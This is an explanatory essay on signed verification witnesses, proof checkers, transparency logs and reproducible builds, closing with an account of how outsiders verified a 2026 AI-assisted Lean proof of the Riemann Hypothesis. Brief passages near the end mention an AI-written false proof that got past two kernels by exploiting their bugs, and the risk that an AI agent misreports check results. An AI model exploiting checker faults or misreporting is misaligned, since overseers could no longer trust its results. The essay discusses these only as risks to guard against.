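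A sound proof checker accepts only true statements, so if re-running it gives evidence that it ran correctly and accepted the proof, that is also evidence that the theorem holds. A learned judge has no such guarantee, so evidence that it ran correctly is evidence only about where the verdict came from. Better hardware or proofs of execution that take less computation won't change this, since they improve the evidence about the run without changing the judge's weights.

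Knowing where a verdict came from still has some value. Researchers measure a judge's error rates for a particular model and prompt, so an auditor can't rely on those rates if the provider quietly used a different model or prompt. Confirming which ones were used lets the auditor apply the measured rate, though the judge may still accept a quarter or more of invalid proofs when the mathematics is hard.

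A provider can also mislead people by choosing which genuine runs to publish. Suppose a judge accepts a certain flawed proof in 20% of runs. If the provider tries ten seeds, it has an 89% chance of at least one acceptance, and it can publish that run with a valid attestation. To rule this out, the provider could commit to a seed before it sees the proof, or log every run in a record it can't later edit. The person who wrote the proof could still reword a sentence and resubmit it for another chance at acceptance.

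## What a signed, re-runnable witness contains and proves

When a small checker produces the verdict, an auditor can repeat the check with little effort, provided that someone has kept the necessary files and recorded how to use them. A signed witness serves this purpose by binding the underlying witness to the claim, the checker's version, the verdict and whoever vouches for the result. An outsider can then repeat the check and identify who is responsible for the result.

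### A program that breaks its rule

*Software Verification Witnesses 2.0* (Ayaziová, Beyer and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of inv-b.c, a 25-line C program. It reads a number n, adds up n more numbers, each between 0 and 255, and then calls an error function if the total is smaller than the last number added. The stated rule is that the program never calls this function. The program appears to follow the rule, because a sum of non-negative numbers can't be smaller than any one of them.

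The program fails because the total's type can hold only the numbers 0 to 255 and starts again from 0 after 255. Suppose n is 2 and the two numbers are 224 and 63. The true total is 287, but the program stores 287 − 256 = 31. Since 31 is less than 63, the program calls the error function, which refutes the claim that it obeys its rule. These inputs come from slides by Ayaziová, Beyer and colleagues (2023), *YAML-Based Format for Violation Witnesses*.

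The checker can be a short script that compiles the program, runs it on the given inputs and returns "refuted" if the program calls the error function. If the program doesn't call it, the script has to abstain, because other inputs might break the rule. A checker could return "confirmed" only with evidence that covers every input.

### The record, field by field

A signed witness for this case could have the following fields.

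| Field | Entry for inv-b.c | Why the auditor needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | Hashes of the program and of the file that states the rule | Fixes which program and which rule the verdict concerns |
| Evidence | Hash of the file with the inputs 2, 224 and 63 | Identifies the witness |
| Checker | Name, version number and hash of the script | Different scripts may carry the same version number |
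| Environment | Hash of a disk image with the compiler and libraries | A different compiler could change the result |
| Command | The exact line that started the checker | An option may switch off a test |
| Verdict | Refuted | Gives the auditor something to compare with a new run |
| Level of assurance | Executed counterexample | Shows how much the verdict covers |
| Time | Date and time of the run | Lets the auditor compare it with later reports of faults or stolen keys |
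| Signer | A laboratory's name and an identifier for its public key | Names who answers for the record |
| Signature | A value computed from all the other fields with the laboratory's private key | Exposes any later change |

A hash identifies the exact build of a checker, which a version number may not do. For example, a sample record in the documentation of Ultimate, a family of verification tools, lists the tool's version as "2.0.1-svn". The "-svn" ending marks a development version, so many slightly different builds may share that label.

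The level of assurance matters most for confirmations. "Confirmed" might mean that someone proved the rule for every input, checked every case up to some limit, or ran some tests and found no fault. If a tester of inv-b.c only tries n = 1, the total always equals the one number added, so all 256 possible values pass. With n = 2, the program breaks its rule on almost half of the possible pairs (32,640 of 65,536). The 256 passes are valid, but the record should describe them as "no fault found for n = 1".

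The record must also be written in a fixed format, because if two programs store the same fields in a different order, the bytes differ and the signature fails. The prototype in *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026), which signs the outputs of AI agents, therefore sorts the fields before signing.

### An outsider's steps

Suppose an auditor receives the record for inv-b.c and trusts neither the laboratory nor the website that hosts the files. The auditor can proceed as follows:

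1. Get the laboratory's public key from a source other than the record, since a forger would include their own key. Check that nobody has revoked the key, and use it to verify the signature.
2. Download the program, rule, inputs, script and disk image from any server that has them, and hash each file. If the hashes match those in the record, it doesn't matter who runs the server.
3. Read the rule and decide whether it is the one that matters.
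4. Read the script, then run it with the recorded command in the recorded environment, isolated from the rest of the computer.
5. Compare the new verdict with the recorded one.
6. Try another checker. The auditor could use a different compiler, or do the sum by hand and see that 31 is less than 63.

The signature and the re-run answer different questions, so either can succeed without the other.

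| Signature | Re-run | What the auditor has learned |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | Same verdict | The verdict follows from the files, and the laboratory vouched for it |
| Valid | Different verdict | The laboratory vouched for a verdict that the files don't reproduce, so the record is incomplete or wrong |
| Valid | Impossible because a file is missing | The laboratory vouched for the verdict |
| Missing or invalid | Same verdict | The verdict follows from the files, but nobody has taken responsibility for it |

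A valid signature shows that someone with the laboratory's private key approved these exact bytes, but not that the laboratory ran the checker. Without a re-run, the auditor has to take the laboratory's word for that. Hardware attestation can provide evidence that the script ran, but an auditor who re-runs the script doesn't need it.

Once a re-run succeeds, the signature has no bearing on whether inv-b.c is faulty, because the inputs break the rule no matter who found them. The signature still matters if a customer wants to know who approved the program, or when a company first knew about the fault. It matters more for checks that few people have the computing power to repeat, such as Heule and colleagues' check of the Pythagorean triples proof.

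### Witnesses in the software verification competition

Researchers have exchanged re-runnable witnesses for more than a decade in SV-COMP, an annual competition for programs that verify other programs. They have good reason not to accept verdicts without witnesses. Masaryk University's lecture slides *Verification Witnesses, SV-COMP, and Test-Comp* report that all but six of the 72 verifiers in the competition's main category from 2018 to 2023 gave at least one invalid result.

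A verifier in SV-COMP has to decide whether a program obeys a rule. If it finds a violation, it also writes a violation witness, which describes a path through the program to the fault. For inv-b.c, the witness by Ayaziová and colleagues describes a path that enters the loop twice, leaves it and reaches the error call on line 17. It doesn't specify the two numbers that make the program take this path, so a separate program called a validator has to find them. Any pair that adds up to 256 or more will do.

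If the verifier concludes that the program obeys the rule, it writes a correctness witness. This usually contains invariants, which are facts that hold every time the program reaches a certain point. The program inv-a.c is the same as inv-b.c except that its total has a much larger type. Its witness contains the invariant that after i additions the total is at most 255 × i, and i is at most 255. The total therefore never exceeds 65,025, which is far too small to wrap around. The validator has to confirm that the invariant holds and then complete the proof, for example by showing that the total is never smaller than the last number added.

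SV-COMP witnesses are tiny compared with SAT proofs. Ayaziová and colleagues measured a median of 28 lines for correctness witnesses from the verifier CPAchecker. The witnesses are small because they leave much of the reasoning to the validator, which therefore needs to be a powerful program. *SV-LIB 1.0* (2025), which defines a newer format, treats validation as the same task as verification with the witness as an aid, so that existing verifiers can serve as validators. A confirmed correctness witness may therefore rest on a large TCB. Violation witnesses allow a smaller one, since a validator can turn the path into a test and run it. *Verification Witnesses* (2022) includes experiments with two validators of this kind, CPA-witness2test and FShell-witness2test.

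The competition's rules give developers a reason to produce witnesses that other tools can check. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) reports that a verifier scores two points for a correct "true" and one for a correct "false", but where a witness is compulsory, it scores nothing unless a validator confirms the witness. It loses 32 points for a wrong "true" and 16 for a false alarm. Verifiers get 15 minutes of processor time per task. In 2026 the organisers cut the limit for validating a correctness witness from 15 minutes to five, to encourage witnesses that are much easier to check than the original problem. The limit for validating a violation witness is a minute and a half.

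The table shows the three medal winners in the main category for C programs in 2026, which had 36,402 tasks.

| Verifier | Tasks that earned points | Correct, but no validator confirmed the witness | False alarms | Faulty programs reported as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAutomizer | 16,550 | 736 | 7 | 3 |
| CPAchecker | 21,632 | 930 | 4 | 0 |
| Symbiotic | 16,158 | 347 | 2 | 3 |

In the category that includes rules like the one for inv-b.c, the verifier ESBMC-kind made no errors, but validators failed to confirm its witnesses for 2,456 tasks, about a quarter of its correct answers. The organisers knew these answers were right because they had the expected results. An auditor checking a new program has no expected results, so without a usable witness they would have to treat such answers as unconfirmed.

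Validators make mistakes too. On correctness witnesses, UAutomizer decided 74,061 cases correctly and wrongly confirmed 11, while CPAchecker wrongly confirmed two and wrongly rejected 16. These error rates are far lower than those of learned judges on hard proofs, but they aren't fully objective. The organisers had no known answer for most witnesses, so they used a vote, which required at least two validators to reach a decision and at least 75% of those to agree. A fault that most validators share would therefore go unnoticed.

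The choice of validator also matters. Ayaziová and colleagues gave 6,729 of CPAchecker's correctness witnesses to two validators. CPAchecker itself confirmed 70% of them, while UAutomizer, which a different team develops, confirmed 44%. UAutomizer refuted only two, so most of the difference comes from witnesses it couldn't decide. An auditor should give more weight to a confirmation from a different tool, because a program that validates its own witnesses may repeat the mistake it made as verifier.

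Many kinds of program still lack usable witnesses. In 2026 SV-COMP had no format for correctness witnesses about memory safety, or for error-call tasks that involve arrays or floating-point numbers, so a correct "true" earned points in those cases without a witness. Validators could test witnesses for termination and for some rules about multi-threaded programs, but the results didn't affect the score. SV-COMP plans to make that validation mandatory from 2027.

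The competition already follows much of the outsider's procedure. Every verifier and validator must have a licence that lets anybody run it and publish the results. The witness format includes the tool's version, the rule, the time, hashes of the input files and, optionally, the command. Beyer and Strejček (2026) published the organisers' archive as *Verification Witnesses from Verification Tools (SV-COMP 2026)*, which stores the witnesses by their hashes. But the format has no signature field, so a witness file alone can't prove which team produced it.

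### Provenance, transparency logs and reproducible builds

Companies that distribute software have the opposite problem. They sign nearly everything, but their customers can seldom repeat the work behind the signature.

In-toto is a framework for signed statements about how people and machines made a piece of software. A statement contains the hash of a file and a set of claims about it. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) specifies that the claims about a finished program should include the source code, the build instructions, the other software that went into it and the service that built it. At its stricter levels, a build service signs the statement and keeps the signing key out of reach of the build steps, so a malicious project can't forge the record of its own build. SLSA also defines a summary of a check's result, which contains the verifier's identity, the policy it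 applied, the time and a verdict of "passed" or "failed". This summary is close to a signed witness, but it has no verdict for an abstention.

Signers often lose control of keys they keep for years. Sigstore, a free signing service, avoids long-lived keys. A developer logs in with an existing account, and Sigstore issues a certificate, valid for about ten minutes, that links the account to a new key. The developer signs the file, throws away the private key and records the signature in a public transparency log.

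A transparency log is a list whose operator can add entries but can't alter or remove any without detection. The operator hashes each entry, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one hash, the root, covers the whole list. To prove that a log of a billion entries contains a certain record, the operator supplies about 30 hashes, which an auditor combines with the record's hash to recompute the root. Another short proof shows that today's list begins with all of yesterday's. The operator could still show different lists to different people, so independent observers need to compare the roots they receive.

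A log entry shows that a record existed by a certain time, which is evidence against backdating, but it doesn't show that the record is true. *Toward a Portable Verification Boundary for Ethereum*, a forum post about public ledgers, reduces verification to hashing a file, comparing the hash with the published one and confirming that the ledger contains it, but a false verdict would pass all three steps.

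Reproducible builds add the missing re-run by having several people compile the same source code in the same environment and compare the resulting programs bit by bit. Builds often differ for trivial reasons, such as a date that the compiler inserts or the order in which it reads the files, so developers have to remove these differences first. In the attack on SolarWinds that came to light in 2020, intruders changed the company's software during the build, and the company then signed and distributed the altered version. The signature was genuine, but an independent build from the original source would have produced a different file.

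If the record contains a hash of the compiled checker, an auditor can use a reproducible build to link that checker to the source code that people have read. The compiler remains in the trusted computing base (TCB), because everyone who reproduced the build may have used the same faulty compiler.

### Signed records for the output of AI systems

Recent proposals apply these methods to AI systems. In *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (2025), a small program compares each number in a language model's answer with trusted data. Every number starts as "unverified", and the program changes the label only if it finds a match that the chosen policy allows. Optional signatures show where the data came from.

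A more ambitious design comes from Avni, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Super-intelligence Survival Guide*, a preprint about what they call proof-carrying output. It extends Necula and Lee's proof-carrying code from programs to answers. For a tax return, the procedure would be roughly this:

1. A tax authority publishes its rules in a formal language.
2. An AI system calculates the tax and writes a formal proof that the result follows from the taxpayer's signed documents and the rules.
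3. An independent checker, such as Rocq, tests the proof.
4. Before anyone acts on the result, the taxpayer commits the question, the rules, the result, the proof, the checker's version and the time to an append-only ledger.
5. The taxpayer reveals the proof only if an auditor asks for it.

The order of these steps stops the taxpayer from choosing a more convenient proof after a dispute begins. Recording the checker's version lets the auditor use the same checker, or find out whether anyone has since reported a fault in it. Avni and colleagues also suggest that authorities publish small language models trained to write the proofs. Nobody has to trust such a model, because it only produces proofs and doesn't check them.

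Avni and colleagues built working examples for taxes, self-driving cars and recommendations. They leave free-form prose, the authenticity of the inputs and the correctness of the formal rules out of scope. A forged receipt would therefore lead to a valid proof of the wrong tax, with an accurate record of how that tax was calculated.

Culotta, an independent researcher in Italy, makes a stronger claim for small checkers in a proposal on Manifund, a website where people donate to research projects. The proposal describes a prototype that tests claims by running them and returns a signed result. A "refuted" result includes an executed counterexample, and a "confirmed" result includes a level of assurance. The checker can also abstain. Culotta tried it on smart-contract vaults, which are programs on a blockchain that hold people's money. Ten language models acting as auditors all flagged a safe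 vault as vulnerable, and they missed a real bug 40% of the time. Culotta reports that the checker made no errors on the same set.

This is the unreviewed claim of a single author. Culotta doesn't give the number of vaults or name the models, and only plans to release the checker and a benchmark, so outsiders can't yet repeat the comparison. Ten models misjudging the same vault is also much weaker evidence than ten independent mistakes would be, because language models share many errors. The absence of false alarms is plausible, since a checker that must execute a counterexample can't produce one for a vault that meets its specification. But somebody had to write that specification, and Culotta acknowledges that getting a usable one with little effort is an unsolved problem. Culotta also reports dropping an earlier framing of the research after five pre-registered tests came back negative.

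### Stolen keys, lost files and secret evidence

A thief who steals a signing key can issue false records with any date. If honest signers always use a transparency log, an auditor can keep accepting the records that entered the log before the theft and reject the rest. The verifier in *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* looks up the signer in its own trusted list, checks that nobody has revoked the key and that the record hasn't expired, and can refuse a record that somebody has already used. Re-running the check also helps, because a thief who signs a false "confirmed" still can't make the evidence pass a sound checker.

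A hash identifies a file without preserving it, so a record can remain after every file it refers to is lost. *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (2026) describes a protocol in which the person who makes a record must keep four files available until a deadline: the policy, the input, the output and its context. If one is missing, the check returns "unavailable". This result is distinct from a disagreement but has the same consequence. The protocol can't establish who is to blame, because a deliberate refusal looks the same as a network failure or a mistake by the person asking.

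The checker's environment needs preserving too. *ARCH-COMP26 Repeatability Evaluation Report* (2026) summarises a competition in which each team submits a Dockerfile, a recipe for setting up a system with all the software its tool needs. The same recipe may fetch newer components years later, so an auditor is better off with a saved copy of the finished system and its hash. File formats also go out of date. To check correctness witnesses in an old format in 2026, SV-COMP's organisers had to use the previous year's versions of the validators.

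If the evidence is secret, perhaps because it includes customers' data, the signer can publish a hash now and show the file to a chosen auditor later. But a plain hash of a short secret gives little protection. The inputs for inv-b.c are three numbers from 0 to 255, so an ordinary computer could hash all 16,777,216 possibilities in well under a minute. To prevent this, the signer has to add a long random number to the file before hashing it. In *Auditor in a box*, both sides instead sign a plan for the check and run it on the confidential data inside attested hardware.

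Zero-knowledge proofs are another option. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) ties each proof to a hash of the compiled calculation and its settings. Any change to them, even a recalibration, invalidates all earlier proofs. A company therefore can't pass an audit with one model and reuse the proof for another, but every update requires new proofs.

### Selective publication

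A signer can publish only favourable records, just as a provider can publish only a judge's favourable runs. A company might check 20 programs, find faults in 15 and publish only the five confirmations, each of which would pass every step of the outsider's procedure. The auditor can notice the omission only if the company had to announce its checks in advance or number its records in a public log, where gaps would show.

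A producer with a false proof could also run it through every checker in the Lean Kernel Arena and publish only an acceptance. The auditor's best protection is to choose the second checker instead of using one the producer suggests.

### Withdrawing a verdict

Nobody can unsign a record, so if someone later finds a soundness bug in the checker, a separate notice is needed. The checker's maintainers can sign a list of the affected versions and publish it in the same log as the original verdicts. The old records stay in place, so people can still see what a signer claimed and when. Anyone who relies on a record has to look for notices as well as revoked keys, because a saved copy of the record won't contain them.

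The fields for the checker and its version make the search practical. After the kernel faults of July 2026, somebody with a complete set of records could have listed every acceptance by an affected version of Lean and rerun the proofs with a repaired one. A proof that passes gets a new record. If a proof fails, the signer should withdraw the confirmation, but the failure doesn't refute the claim, which may have another proof. If nobody kept the proof, as with the proofs that Szeider streamed to the checker, the claim is undecided again until somebody finds a proof.

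Other verdicts may depend on a withdrawn one. If a theorem uses a lemma from a library, the theorem's record should include the lemma's hash, so that an auditor can trace every result that relied on the lemma. Counterexamples usually survive a fault in the checker, because they are easy to check another way. If the script for inv-b.c had a bug, the signer might have to issue a new record, but 224 and 63 would still add up to 31 in the program and break its rule.

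## How outsiders checked the 2026 Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis

An auditor can check the counterexample for the 25-line program inv-b.c by hand, but in November 2026 mathematicians had to check a proof too long for anyone to read. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, published a four-page note claiming that he had proved the Riemann Hypothesis with the company's language model, Claude. He released the proof as a Lean library of 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). At 100 lines an hour, the pace assumed earlier for reading a kernel, one person would need about 87 years of full-time work to read it. The maintainers of Lean and Mathlib certified the proof on 21 November.

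The hypothesis concerns the zeta function. For a number s greater than 1, the function's value at s is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ and so on. Mathematicians extend the function to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. It is zero at −2, −4, −6 and the other negative even numbers. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2. These zeros determine how far the count of primes up to a given size differs from a smooth estimate, and number theorists have proved many results that assume he was right.

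Outsiders had reasons for caution. Anthropic had a lot to gain from the announcement. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Leaves Clay Institute Weighing Its $1* (2026) notes that the company went public on the Nasdaq the same week. Alpöge also couldn't fully vouch for the argument himself. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as saying he was presenting it "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics".

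Fortunately, somebody had already set out what to check. On 12 November Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had published four questions to ask about any proof that people describe as verified in Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) turned them into four criteria:

1. The formal statement is the right one.
2. The library compiles.
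3. The theorem it proves is exactly that statement.
4. The proof is valid and doesn't exploit a fault in Lean.

### The statement

Mathlib already contained a formal statement of the Riemann Hypothesis. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had reported on it in a peer-reviewed journal article, *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, more than a year before the proof existed. The statement is that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor of the form −2(n + 1) for a whole number n (−2, −4, −6 and so on), then the real part of s is 1/2. It excludes 1 because the zeta function has no value there, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns an arbitrary one.

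Alpöge used this statement as it stood, so he and Claude could not replace it with an easier one. An auditor can read it in a minute, but its meaning depends on Mathlib's definition of the zeta function, which depends on many other definitions. When Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, exported the statement with four related ones, the file contained 51,692 declarations (definitions, lemmas and the like). The communities relied on experts in Lean and number theory who had already examined the definition.

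People can also test a definition by using it. The project that Loeffler and Stoll describe proved Dirichlet's theorem, which implies, for instance, that the sequence 3, 7, 11, 15 and so on contains infinitely many primes. The proof uses a family of functions that includes the zeta function, so a badly wrong definition would probably have made it fail. HeadTopics reports that after Alpöge's release, Sutherland tested whether the new proof could establish other statements mathematically equivalent to the Riemann Hypothesis. This test would miss an error in the definition only if those statements were still provable.

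The certificate covers only the classical Riemann Hypothesis. Alpöge's library has four other main theorems, including the corresponding claim for Dirichlet L-functions. Anyone who wants to rely on those has to read their statements separately.

### The same file from dozens of computers

Sutherland published a log of the checks, with the files needed to repeat them, on a page of MIT's mathematics department. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that all 175,187 files had compiled without errors under Lean 4.33.1 by 16:43 UTC on the day of the release. Sutherland also compared 8,322 compiled Mathlib files and 378 from other libraries with the official copies, and every byte matched. This ruled out an altered Mathlib, such as one that changed the definition of the zeta function to make the proof easier.

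Successful compilation alone is weak evidence, because a malicious library could interfere with the kernel while it compiles. The communities therefore checked an export file. Sutherland's export is a 7.7 GB download that expands to 61.6 GB, about ten times the size of Mathlib's.

According to the communities, dozens of people compiled the library within a day and obtained the same export file. Anyone with that file can rely on someone else's check of it, because a matching hash shows that they have the same proof. The agreement also makes it unlikely that a compromised computer or a program that behaves differently on different machines altered the file. Identical files don't show that the proof is valid, because a program that writes the same false proof on every machine would also produce them.

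An auditor who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can skip compilation and start from the export. Compiling matters to people who want to study the library or build on it, because it shows that the source they read produces the proof the checkers accepted.

### The theorem and the statement

A theorem named riemannHypothesis could still prove something other than the Riemann Hypothesis. To rule this out, the communities wrote a separate challenge file that states the hypothesis and imports only Mathlib. Two programs, comparator and a comparison mode in con-leche (one of the checkers from the Lean Kernel Arena), then compared this statement and all the definitions it depends on with the theorem in Alpöge's library. According to Sutherland's log, con-leche confirmed all five main theorems at 21:19 UTC on 20 November.

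Someone could also have tampered with the challenge. Sutherland's export of it had the same hash as one that a separate GitHub project had published, so if one was wrong, the other was wrong in the same way.

The communities describe the two comparison tools as independent. They are separate programs, but comparator comes from the Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean, and con-leche's source is in Lean's own collection of projects. An auditor who wanted more distance from Lean's developers could write another comparison program, which would only have to read two data files and check that certain entries match. Both exports come from the same export program. If that program wrote the same incorrect definition of the zeta function in both files, the comparison would succeed and the checkers would accept a proof about a different function. An export error in the proof itself would be less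 dangerous because it would normally make a checker reject the file.

### The checkers' verdicts

The table shows the state of Sutherland's log at 22:05 UTC on 20 November, a few hours after the library had finished compiling.

| Checker | What it read | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's official kernel, one file at a time | Compiled files | Accepted all 175,187 |
| nanoda | Full export | Accepted in 27 minutes 42 seconds on 80 threads |
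| con-leche, current development version | Full export | Accepted in 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 threads |
| lean4lean, one file at a time | Compiled files | Accepted all 175,187, five of them on a second attempt |
| con-leche and con-ron, older versions supplied with Lean 4.36.0 | Full export | Declined |
| Lean's official kernel | Full export | Still running on a single thread |

The five files that needed a second attempt contain long calculations that the checker has to carry out itself. Lean4lean reached its default step limit on these files, so Sutherland raised the limit and ran them again. This is safe because the limit only stops checks that take too long and doesn't affect which steps lean4lean accepts as valid.

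The older versions of con-leche and con-ron declined the proof because it contains a kind of recursive type they don't support. A newer version of con-leche supports this type and accepted all 1,468,418 declarations in the export. The communities list con-ron among the checkers they used, so presumably somebody ran a newer version of it too. The correctness proofs of both programs assume that set theory is consistent. An auditor who relies on these proofs should confirm that they cover the newly supported type.

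Sutherland also listed the axioms behind the five theorems and found only the three standard ones. This check matters because Lean 4.33.1 includes the July and August kernel repairs but still has the fault that Trail of Bits used for its short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem, and that trick would have added a fourth axiom to the list.

A later result, by contrast, does have extra axioms. On 29 November the company Axiom Math announced an extension of Alpöge's method to further zeta functions. According to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, an independent check the next day confirmed that the code compiles and uses exactly three additional axioms, all declared by Axiom Math. Each stands for a theorem from the mathematical literature. Someone still has to confirm that the axioms match those theorems, so at the start of December the extension was not yet fully confirmed.

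### Did the official kernel finish?

The communities' joint statement, published at 13:55 UTC on 21 November, lists Lean's official kernel among the programs that had checked the exported proof. But *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, says that the official kernel was still running on the full export on 22 November, and that an end-to-end check was also in progress. menow.fr's *Claude face à Riemann*, which describes Sutherland's log as of 16:10 UTC that day, also mentions unfinished full replays. On 23 November, Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* reported that all the kernels had accepted the proof, but it gave a running time only for nanoda.

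A rough estimate supports the reports of 22 November. Nanoda ran on 80 threads for almost 28 minutes, so it could have used up to 37 hours of processor time. On Mathlib, the official kernel needs about twice as much processor time as nanoda, and it runs on a single thread, so the full export might take it about three days. A run that long could not have finished within a day of the release. The estimate is too high if many of nanoda's threads were idle, and another computer may have been faster than Sutherland's. The joint statement may also refer to the run in which the official kernel went through the compiled files one at a time. These accounts don't establish whether the official kernel ever finished checking the full export.

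The unfinished run leaves only a narrow gap. The official kernel had accepted every step of the proof from the compiled files, and two other kernels, nanoda and con-leche, had accepted the export. Finishing the run would mainly guard against maliciously malformed compiled files. Such files could in principle make the official kernel and lean4lean accept an invalid proof, but they could not affect nanoda and con-leche, which didn't read them.

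### What the verdict rested on

Nobody had to trust Anthropic, Alpöge or Claude, all on the producer's side. Claude played a small part in the audit, because Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. If the agent had misreported a result, Sutherland's log would be wrong. But the log lists the hashes, the checker versions and the exact commands, so other people can repeat the runs without any AI system. Comparator needs roughly 100 GB of memory and 70 GB of disk space. Con-leche needs about 50 GB of memory and takes under four minutes on a 64-thread machine of a kind anyone can rent.

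The log contains most of what a signed witness would: the statement, evidence, checkers, commands, verdicts and times. Sutherland's name and the log's presence on MIT's website indicate who is responsible for it.

An auditor still has to rely on several things:

- Mathlib's definitions mean what mathematicians think they mean.
- Lean's logic is consistent, or at least the set theory behind con-leche's correctness proof is.
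- The export program wrote the statement correctly.
- At least one of the checkers that accepted the proof was right, and so were its compiler and the computer it ran on.

Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* argues that a bug in one version of Lean's kernel is unlikely to be present in another. This argument is weaker than it sounds when an AI system has written the proof and can read the checkers' source code, because the Collatz disproof got past two kernels with two different bugs. A false proof of the Riemann Hypothesis would have had to get past nanoda, con-leche, lean4lean and the official kernel after the July repairs. Sutherland told *Scientific American* that the chance of something being amiss was "approximately zero", according to Xataka.

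Further evidence came on 25 November, when Luke Sernau of Anthropic, several colleagues and Claude published a version of the proof with about 76,000 lines, 99.6% fewer than the original. Root.cz reports that it proves the same five theorems and passed independent checks. It still contains a long argument that mathematicians recognise as number theory, whereas Gopinathan's shortened version of the Collatz disproof contained only a small proof of False that exploited the kernels' faults. Someone reading 100 lines an hour full-time could finish the shortened Riemann proof in about four and a half months.

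### Formal acceptance and human understanding

Conventional refereeing can take far longer and end with less certainty. According to Xataka, twelve referees for the *Annals of Mathematics* spent four years studying the proof of Kepler's conjecture that Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced in 1998, and said only that they were 99% sure of it. That doubt led Hales to start the Flyspeck project. Alpöge's readers had much stronger evidence after one day, but unlike those referees, they had hardly begun to learn why the theorem is true.

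In his note, Alpöge hints at the method by calling the argument a descendant of one by Stepanov for a simpler version of the problem. thezvi quotes the passage at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Stepanov's argument uses multiplicity, the number of times a function vanishes at the same point, which has no obvious counterpart for whole numbers. Ideas from a simpler setting led Alpöge and Claude to try a chain of constructions called theta lifts as a substitute. Alpöge credits Claude with suggesting the chain's length, √X for a sum of X terms. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has since explained the basic argument in 15 steps. According to Root.cz, one central idea is to build mathematical objects that must be divisible by very high powers but can't be very large, and the conflict between these requirements leads to the bound with 1/2.

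Two longer accounts, of 1,687 and 1,155 pages, follow the proof in ordinary mathematical language. AI systems did much of the writing, and by about 1 December no independent person had reviewed either account in full. Readers had raised points about terminology and technical details, but nobody had substantiated a fundamental error in Alpöge's proof. Either account could be wrong even if the formal proof is right, since no kernel has checked the prose.

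Alessandro Maria Masullo is working on a different proof, in a 940-page manuscript. People can read it in the usual way, but thezvi reports that Masullo himself says it has several problems and is far from ready.

Critics have mostly questioned the result's value rather than its correctness. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard said he was "super excited" that somebody had solved the problem but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI, and he noted that no human yet fully understood it. In a stronger criticism, quoted in The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, the mathematician Eugenia Cheng compared the proof to inventing a helicopter that can fly to the top of Everest, which would be a great achievement in helicopter technology but "nothing to do with mountaineering". Her objection doesn't depend on whether the checkers are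 sound. The formal proof establishes a fact that other people can use, but most of the work of explaining that fact remains.

The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on its website on 22 November, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The prize rules require publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Martin Bridson, the institute's president, called the announcement historic but said that the rules predated AI and that the institute hadn't decided what to do. On 6 December, AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026) reported a firmer position, that formal verification alone doesn't meet the rules and that mathematicians must also understand the proof. That report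 relies on a single source. Even if a journal had published the proof that day, the institute couldn't have considered an award before December 2028.
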